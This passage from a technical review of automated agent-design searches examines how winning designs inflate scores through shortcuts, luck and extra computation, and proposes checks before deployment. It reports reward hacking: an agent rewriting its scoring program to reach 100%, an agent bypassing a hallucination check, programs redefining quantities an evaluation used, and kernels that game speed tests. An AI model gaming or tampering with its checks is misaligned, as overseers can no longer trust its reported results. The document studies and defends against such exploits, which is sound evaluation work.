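Much more of the gain on SWE-bench remained after the analysis, but this remainder is not always a real improvement. In two Meta-Harness searches there, the analysis found neither shortcuts nor extra computation, so the whole gain counted as remainder. Yet both winning designs did worse than the starting design on held-out tasks. They had gained only 4 and 6 tasks out of 48 on the search set, so the winner's curse may explain those gains. Gains from luck stay in the remainder because they don't come from a specific piece of code that can be disabled.

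### What the analysis and held-out items can miss

Ding and colleagues treat the share attributed to shortcuts as a lower bound, because the analysis removes only shortcuts that the agent or the reviewer recognises and can disable without damaging the rest of the program. Any others stay in the neutralised copy and count towards the remainder, which is therefore an upper bound on real improvement. The shortcut share could still be too high in a particular case if disabling a shortcut also removed something useful.

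Testing designs on held-out items reveals many shortcuts. Outside ALFWorld, the gain on held-out items was smaller than the gain on the search set in 13 of 15 settings, and less than half as large in 8.

Held-out items can fail to reveal a shortcut if it also works on them, as in LiveMath. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result was possible, and it was the correct answer every time. All three search methods found this shortcut. The option also appeared in 53 of the 124 test questions and was always correct there too. One winning design got all 53 of those right but only 22 of the other 71, so its accuracy was 60% on the full test and 31% on the questions where the shortcut does not work.

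For ALFWorld, Ding and colleagues deliberately included rooms and task types in the held-out set that were absent from the search set. The program that makes no model calls still solved 93.3% of the held-out games. It had a recipe for cooling objects, although none of the search games involved cooling. Ding and colleagues suggest that the meta agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had prior knowledge of the benchmark. If so, it could write rules for tasks absent from the search set, and testing on new games from the same simulator would not detect those rules.

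Choosing the winning design by its score on a separate validation set improved held-out performance in 10 of 16 Meta-Harness settings and reduced it in the other 6.

### Security gains that shrank

A shortcut can also make a design look safer than it is. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) studied searches for agent designs that write secure code. The code has to pass functional tests and block a known attack. The study used two benchmarks. The tasks in SecRepoBench are to fill in missing code in C and C++ projects, and those in BaxBench are to write complete web back ends.

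Each search used about 30 tasks. Yu and colleagues then tested the winning designs on tasks chosen to differ from those, such as programs with unfamiliar kinds of crash. Security is the share of tasks on which the code blocks the attack. The table shows the gain in security over the starting design, in percentage points.

| Search method and objective | SecRepoBench, search tasks | SecRepoBench, different tasks | BaxBench, search tasks | BaxBench, different tasks |
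|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, functionality only | 3.3 | −3.4 | 3.6 | −7.1 |
| Meta-Harness, security only | 13.3 | 3.3 | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Meta-Harness, both | 16.6 | 3.3 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, both in one score | 20.0 | 0.0 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Harmony Harness, both kept separate | 36.6 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 10.7 |

The gain shrank in all ten comparisons, and Harmony Harness kept about half of it. A single task is worth more than 3 points, so the differences between the other methods may be due to one or two tasks.

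Much of the losses that Yu and colleagues present as a failure to carry over to different tasks had already appeared on fresh SecRepoBench tasks with familiar kinds of crash. On those tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine's winning design was no more secure than the starting design. This suggests that its gain came from luck or from rules that suited only the search tasks. Yu and colleagues found such rules in the code of some designs from those runs, which assumed that every task involved the same kind of memory error and applied the same repair. The search kept these designs because the assumption was right often enough.

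### The case for a separate security objective

Harmony Harness maintains several designs, each with its own weights for functionality and security. It judges a design by its largest weighted shortfall from the best score so far on each objective. Suppose the best score is 80% on both. One design scores 80% on functionality and 60% on security, while another scores 70% and 68%. The first has the higher average, 70% to 69%, but with equal weights Harmony Harness ranks the second higher because its largest shortfall is 12 points instead of 20.

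Yu and colleagues argue that scoring designs by a weighted average of security and functionality lets a search sacrifice security whenever functionality is easier to gain. Setting a minimum requirement for security instead gives designs no credit for exceeding it.

In Yu and colleagues' comparison on SecRepoBench, security reached 93% with separate objectives, 73% with a weighted average and 60% with a minimum requirement. The share of tasks with code that was both functional and secure differed less, at 77%, 70% and 60%. All these scores come from the tasks used in the search, so they may be inflated. The experiments are also a weak test of a rule for handling trade-offs, because the two objectives rarely conflicted on these benchmarks, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

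The argument for measuring security separately is stronger than the argument for this particular rule. When the search rewarded only functionality, security on the different tasks fell below its starting level on both benchmarks, though only by one or two tasks. A designer who measured only functionality would have missed this drop.

### Perfect scores and interference

A separate security score can still be wrong. In one variant, Yu and colleagues let the meta agent read the grader's raw error output and accepted any design whose functional score did not fall. The winning design scored 100% for functionality, for security and for both together, on tasks where the starting design scored 47% for both together. But Yu and colleagues found insecure code when they inspected the winning design's output.

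They had isolated every run and locked the scoring files, so the design had not altered the grader. They do not explain how the insecure code passed, but a test that tries a known attack may miss other weaknesses. When they deliberately ran the agent without the isolation and locked files, it changed the scoring program and again got 100% on everything.

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes a similar incident in an experiment separate from the main runs. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to reduce hallucinations, such as an agent falsely claiming that it had used a tool. One of the resulting agents bypassed the check for hallucinations, while another did not. Agents hacked the score more often when they could see the code for the checks.

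Designs can exploit a scorer even when they cannot modify it. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, cannot change the user's evaluation function. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with it over three months. Loopholes were a frequent problem. One mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." In another's experiments, a program redefined a basic quantity that the evaluation relied on.

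The mathematicians usually discovered loopholes one at a time. They started an exploratory experiment, watched how it developed, then revised the evaluation and started again. The study shows that users were familiar with the problem, but Bäuerle and colleagues do not report how many experiments had loopholes.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a design with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents, and that later designs can inherit its trick. With the settings in AFlow's main text, a design with a false score of 100% would be chosen as the parent 87% of the time if the other two designs on the list scored about 70%. However, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a series of designs in which hacking declined.

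### Would weaker feedback make this worse?

Most of the searches in this section scored designs using correct answers or executable tests. No published study appears to have compared how often designs exploit the items or the scorer under different kinds of feedback, so the effect of weaker feedback has to be inferred. It would probably make exploits harder to notice, but it is less clear that it would make them more common.

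*Evo-Bench* (2026) notes that the access a meta agent needs to diagnose failures, which can include the expected answers, also creates opportunities for reward hacking. If experts only reject options, the meta agent could have less to exploit, because there are no expected answers to copy. But a list of the rejected options would be almost as useful to it, because a design that avoids them all gets a perfect score. Scoring by rejections also creates the loophole for blank answers described earlier.

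A meta agent could probably still discover a strong pattern in the items. Suppose each LiveMath search question had five options, and the feedback rejected one wrong option at random instead of giving the correct answer. The recurring option is always correct, so it would never be rejected. If it were wrong in all 21 questions, the chance of it never being rejected would be only 0.2%. A meta agent that could read the rejections would therefore have good evidence that the option is safe to choose.

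The designer would have much less evidence that something was wrong. Suppose the winner gets 31% of the other 14 search questions right, the same rate as on the test questions without the recurring option. The designer would see about ten mistakes with correct answers, all on questions where the shortcut does not work, but only about two with rejections. There is a 7% chance that rejections would reveal none, giving the design a perfect score on all 35 questions.

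Measuring how much a shortcut contributes would also be harder, because each part of the gain is a difference between two scores. In the earlier comparison of two designs on 120 rejections, that difference had a standard error of 7 points, so an effect of 5 points could easily go undetected. Reading the code requires no labels, but *Evo-Bench* cautions that pattern matching alone cannot reliably detect reward hacking. If an LLM judge supplies the score, a design can also exploit the judge's preference for certain wording.

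The AlphaEvolve users could often judge whether progress was real by looking at the mathematical object a program had constructed. Many designers would not be able to check their results this way. Bäuerle and colleagues expect that fields where results are harder to verify automatically will need better diagnostic tools. For example, a cardiologist who has ruled out heart disease cannot necessarily tell whether a design was right to answer "epilepsy", let alone whether it used a shortcut to reach that answer.

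## Checking a design before it is used

A design may score highest because of luck, a shortcut or extra model calls. The designer has to plan checks for these problems before the search starts, because labels used to guide the search can't also be used to score the winner fairly.

| Step | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the true objective and the smallest worthwhile gain | The score leaves out something important, or the gain is too small to matter |
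| 2. Reserve fresh labels | Nothing is left for a fair comparison |
| 3. Isolate the scorer | Designs that read or change the grading code |
| 4. Limit what the meta agent sees | Designs that fit particular questions |
| 5. Search, and re-measure each accepted design | A lucky score that blocks later improvements |
| 6. Re-score the starting design and the winner | A gain that exists only on the search set |
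| 7. Test the winner for shortcuts | Patterns that fresh items share with the search set |
| 8. Match computation | A gain that comes only from more model calls |
| 9. Decide by a rule set in advance | A standard that shifts to suit the result |

Most of the evidence for these steps comes from searches that used correct answers or executable tests, so their value with weaker feedback is partly inferred.

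### The objective and the label budget

The designer first writes down what the design is for, including anything the score leaves out, such as cost or safety. Each omitted goal needs its own measurement, as security did in Yu and colleagues' searches. The designer then sets the smallest gain worth having, because it determines how many fresh labels the final comparison needs.

Suppose a hospital would replace its current classifier only for a gain of about 6 points, and each abstract has four options. The new design alone is right on 8% of abstracts, the old one alone on 2%, and both are wrong with different answers on another 5%. By the variance formulas for comparing two designs, a standard error of 3 points requires

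$$n_{\text{ord}}=\frac{0.10-0.06^2}{0.03^2}\approx 107 \quad\text{or}\quad n_{\text{comp}}=\frac{3\,(0.10+2\times 0.05)-0.06^2}{0.03^2}\approx 663$$

fresh ordinary or complementary labels. All the figures in this budget are original calculations from invented disagreement rates and do not come from a published experiment.

With a standard error of 3 points, a true gain of 6 points would pass a one-sided test at the 5% level only about 64% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 166 ordinary labels or 1,020 complementary labels.

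The number of expert replies measures effort better than the number of labels. The table shows how many yes/no replies it takes to reach a standard error of 3 points, using the same disagreement rates for ten options as for four.

| Way of labelling | Replies, four options | Replies, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| One reply per abstract, using only the rejections | 884 | 2,218 |
| One reply per abstract, using rejections and yes answers | 289 | 722 |
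| Asking until the answer is known | 241 | 578 |
| Asking only about the two designs' answers, where they differ | 32 | 32 |

With four options, collecting 663 rejections also produces about 221 yes answers, for a total of 884 replies. Combining both kinds of label with the best weights cuts that total to 289, but fully diagnosing 107 abstracts takes only 241. Full diagnoses are therefore the better choice if each takes less expert effort than about 2.7 single replies. If the alternative is a set of rejections with no yes answers, that limit rises to 6.2 rejections. Diagnoses also don't depend on the uniformity condition, and they show which mistakes a design makes.

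The designer can save much more by labelling only the abstracts on which the two designs disagree, since both designs score the same on the rest. The designs would disagree on about 16 of 107 abstracts. For each of these, the specialists for the two chosen options can say whether either design is right, which takes about 32 replies in total. Testing so few abstracts also makes an expensive test more realistic. If a laboratory test costs as much as 20 replies, testing 16 abstracts costs as much as 320 replies, compared with 2,140 for all 107.

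The specialists should not know which design chose which option. These 16 cases measure only the gain, so a designer who needs either design's accuracy must label some abstracts chosen at random. The method is less suitable for the search itself, because each new design disagrees with the others on different abstracts and would need new replies.

### Protecting the scorer

Designs should run where they cannot read the labels or change the grading code. Without this protection, the agent in Yu and colleagues' experiment rewrote the scoring program.

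*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Weco AI's study of its own system, describes a more benign case. A scoring script failed on every test case whenever one case failed, and the search produced an agent that patched the fault. The study points out that the search repaired the broken evaluation and did not exploit it. But the patch shows that an agent's code could affect how its own held-out score was calculated, and another agent might have exploited that access.

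A second agent can also read each program after scoring and reject any that exploit the scorer. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* tested this safeguard with Vesper, a system that evolves programs. The task was to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human result is 2.634. Without screening, the stronger of two models produced programs with scores above 10 billion. The second agent rejected 7.8% of that model's programs in one setting and 16.6% in another, but none of the weaker model's programs.

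The paper claims that screening improved the stronger model's results, but its figures do not support this. After the researchers discarded every score above 3, the best valid score was 2.63599 with or without screening. Screening also used part of the token budget, so in one comparison the search tried 338 programs instead of 452. Each setting had only two runs, and the paper does not report how many exploits the second agent missed or how many legitimate programs it rejected.

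A simple cut-off worked in this case because a score of 10 billion is obviously impossible for a real packing. It would not catch a medical classifier with a false score of 85%, because that score is believable. Screening may therefore be more useful for design searches than this experiment suggests, though the exploits would probably also be harder to recognise.

### Limiting what the meta agent sees

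A meta agent can tailor a design to the search questions only if it learns something about them. *VHarness-SRSI* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) varied how much the meta agent could learn in searches for programs that answer questions about long videos. In one version, the meta agent could read the questions and logs and look at the video frames. In another, each answer had a meaningless identifier, and the meta agent saw only whether the answer was right and counts such as the number of frames the design had viewed.

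Both versions averaged about 71% accuracy on the 446 search questions over three searches each. On the 891 held-out questions, hiding the content raised accuracy from 65.4% to 66.9%, and the gap between the two sets fell from 5.6 to 4.3 points. The 1.5-point improvement has a standard error of about 0.8 points, judging by the variation between searches, so it is encouraging but not conclusive.

Lin and colleagues also examined all the designs from a larger set of searches. When the meta agent had full access, a one-point lead over another design on the search set corresponded to an average lead of only 0.30 points on held-out questions, compared with 0.54 points when the content was hidden. Meta agents that could read the questions quoted them in their code more often than chance would explain, mostly in comments about the cases that had motivated a design.

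This does not necessarily conflict with the Meta-Harness experiment, in which full logs led to much better designs. That experiment compared full logs against only code and overall scores, while Lin and colleagues' restricted meta agent still knew which questions each design got right and how it behaved. Showing detailed logs with the content of the questions removed may be a reasonable compromise.

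In a search based on rejections, the meta agent could be told only whether a design avoided the rejected option on each item, not which option was rejected. It would then not be given a list of options to avoid.

### Separate scores for the search and the selection

AIDE², the system in the Weco study, uses one score to guide AI research agents and another to select among them. These agents are programs that call a language model to improve a piece of code. While an agent works on a task, it sees a public score. Once it has chosen a solution, the system grades that solution on private data, and an outer search selects agents by their average private grade. A trick that raises only the public score therefore doesn't help an agent win. Every agent also has the same budget for a given task, so none can win by using a larger budget.

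In an eight-day run, the outer search proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The researchers then tested the starting agent and two later ones on a kind of task the search had not used. The agents had to speed up kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors, and saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. Afterward, the researchers put the kernels into real training programs.

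A kernel counted as reward hacking if it appeared more than 2% faster when tested by itself but then crashed in the training program or lost more than half of its speed-up there. The starting agent hacked in 55% of cases, the agent from step 47 in 39%, and the final agent in 32%. An agent that Weco's staff had developed by hand over two years hacked in 39%.

The test covered 38 combinations of kernel and training program, so the fall from 55% to 32% means a drop from 21 cases to 12. If the cases were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 11 points, and chance would be unlikely to explain the whole fall. But the cases are probably not fully independent, because they use only three types of training program.

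The study shows that reward hacking can decline during a search that never measures it. However, it reports no run that selected agents by the public score, so it does not show that separating the scores caused the decline. The researchers also could not identify which rewrites were responsible. One possible cause is an instruction in the final agent's prompts to write robust solutions, with a reminder that a private test will follow. Some of the decline may also reflect better engineering, since a legitimate kernel that works poorly inside a training program counts as a hack under this definition.

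Three runs give more direct evidence that the separation affects selection. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the public score, so selecting by that score could have accepted some of them. Noise in the private grade probably explains part of the disagreement.

When labels are scarce, splitting them to compute separate scores makes each score less precise. In the earlier example, dividing 120 rejections into two sets of 60 would raise the standard error of the difference between two designs from 7 points to 10. Hu and Tang's select-then-confirm rule, which also divided the search set, did no better than greedy acceptance. A project with few labels could instead use them all for selection and use an LLM judge for diagnosis.

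### Re-measuring each accepted design

In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a case of lock-in. During a search for agents that plan trips, one lucky score became the standard for later proposals, and the search then rejected eight proposals in a row. In later searches, they ran each accepted design four more times on the same 48 tasks and used the new average as the standard.

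In three rounds of one such search, the winning designs first scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 on a scale from 0 to 1, then 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when scored again. The correction is not always large. In another search, with a larger executor model, the three accepted designs averaged 0.378 both times.

Choosing the higher-scoring proposal in each round probably explains only part of the drop. Each round had two proposals, and picking the higher-scoring of two equally good ones would raise a four-run average by less than 0.01. Tian and colleagues also found that a design's score could change by up to 0.05 from one night to another. They compared an early search with later ones, which is not a controlled test of whether re-measurement leads to a better final design.

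Running a design again on the same tasks does not correct for luck in the choice of tasks or labels. In searches that use expert feedback, re-measuring is therefore worthwhile mainly for designs whose answers vary between runs, and the final check on fresh labels is still necessary.

Tian and colleagues also found that their loop had accepted edits that never ran, including one that referred to a missing file. Before judging an edit, they now require evidence that the new code ran at least once, a check that needs no labels.

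### Re-scoring the starting design and the winner

After the search, the designer stops changing the winning design and scores both it and the starting design on the items not used in the search. In Hu and Tang's runs, scoring on 64 unused items removed the average bias, but 64 were too few to detect small gains.

The starting design needs to be scored again too. In Tian and colleagues' search with the larger model, the starting design scored 0.305 at the beginning and 0.348 when they measured it again on the same tasks. The final design scored 0.404 in that later comparison, a gain of 0.056. Using the starting design's old score would have made the gain 0.099.

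If the winner does badly and the designer uses the result to improve it, the next winner needs new labels.

### Changing the test conditions

Fresh items can miss a shortcut that works on the whole benchmark, as with the recurring answer option in LiveMath. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, keep the tasks and answers the same but change how the test presents them. Let $R(c)$ be a design's score under the original conditions and $R_b(c)$ its score under the altered ones. For a winner $\hat c$ and a starting design $c_0$, the amount of the gain that disappears is

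$$\Delta_b=[R(\hat c)-R(c_0)]-[R_b(\hat c)-R_b(c_0)].$$

Including the starting design matters because the altered test may be harder for every design.

While searching for designs, the CHASE system tests whether their gains survive changes in presentation. One agent edits the design, and another looks for a presentation change that would eliminate the gain. A program checks that the change leaves the tasks and answers intact, and the system confirms the effect on questions that neither agent has used. Later designs must then keep most of their gain under that change.

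In one search on questions about United States Treasury documents, the meta agent added an instruction for the executor model to keep an explicit unit for every number in a calculation. The new design gained 8.2 points on the 49 search questions, but it scored 5.1 points below the starting design when the document search tool returned the same text in a different format. The instruction sounds sensible, so a person reading the program would probably not have suspected a problem.

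Zhu and colleagues also compared CHASE with a rival search method, HarnessEvolve, on 21 software repair tasks that neither method had used, with five runs per task. When they changed the formatting of the problem descriptions and the order of fields in the tools' output, HarnessEvolve's gain over the starting design fell from 8.6 to 3.8 points, or from nine extra successful runs out of 105 to four. CHASE's gain fell from 11.4 to 10.5 points, or from twelve extra runs to eleven. The 95% interval for CHASE's gain before the change runs from 1.9 to 22.9 points, so the test is too small to show reliably which method is better. CHASE also had an advantage because its search had found this change and required designs to withstand it.

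An experiment with artificial accounting tasks provides stronger evidence. Zhu and colleagues built shortcuts into the tasks, ran the searches, and then scored the winning designs on a version that had no shortcuts and that neither method had access to.

| Design | Accuracy with shortcuts | Accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 81.9% | 15.2% |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6% | 18.3% |
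| CHASE | 87.2% | 38.3% |

Choosing by the original score would have favored HarnessEvolve's design, but CHASE's design was right about twice as often once the shortcuts were gone. CHASE's design still lost more than half of its accuracy, so a design that withstands the changes a search finds can still fail under other changes.

This test suits projects with scarce expert labels, because specialists don't have to relabel items if a change leaves the correct answer the same. For medical abstracts, the designer could shuffle the list of categories, reword the instructions or remove the section headings. However, $\Delta_b$ is a difference between two gains, so the designer can detect only large losses with a small set of labels. Ding and colleagues' method of disabling suspicious code is a useful complement, but someone has to recognise the shortcut first.

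### Matching computation and deciding

The starting design should also get as much computation as the winning design, because extra model calls can account for most of a gain, as Ding and colleagues found on CREATE.

Lin and colleagues' full method hides the questions from the meta agent and develops parts of the program separately before combining them. On average over four benchmarks, its designs scored 3.4 points higher than those from a standard search. But they often used more frames from each video, such as 106 per question on one benchmark, compared with 55 for the standard search's designs. When Lin and colleagues considered only designs that used no more frames than the standard search's, the lead fell to 1.7 points.

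The designer then applies the decision rule set at the start of the project. Suppose the fresh labels show a gain of 6 points with a standard error of 3. This is good evidence of some improvement, but the true gain is about as likely to be below 6 points as above it. If the new design costs no more to run and its mistakes are no more harmful, the designer can reasonably adopt it. If switching is expensive or a new kind of mistake could hurt patients, the rule could require the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed the smallest worthwhile gain. Meeting that requirement takes more labels or a larger measured gain.

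Even a real gain may leave a design too inaccurate to use. A classifier that improves from 62% to 68% accuracy still gets almost a third of the abstracts wrong, and whether that is acceptable depends on how people will use its answers.

### A checklist for reported gains

A reader can ask most of the same questions about a gain that someone else reports:

- Which items produced the published figure, and did the researchers also use them to choose a design, a variant or a stopping point?
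- Did the starting design and the winner run on the same items, with the same model version and at about the same time?
- How many searches does the result come from?
- How many variants did the researchers try, and do they report all of them?
- What kind of labels did they use, and how many?
- Did real experts supply the labels? If so, how often were they wrong, and did they tend to reject the same kinds of option?
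- How does the scorer treat blank or invalid answers?
- What could the meta agent read, and could any design change the files that scored it?
- Has anyone read the winning program and a sample of its answers? A perfect score is a reason to look more closely.
- Does the gain survive a change in presentation that the search had not already used?
- How well does the starting design do with the same number of model calls?
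- Does the company that sells or develops the system also run the evaluation, and has anyone else repeated it?
- How accurate is the winning design on cases like the reader's own?
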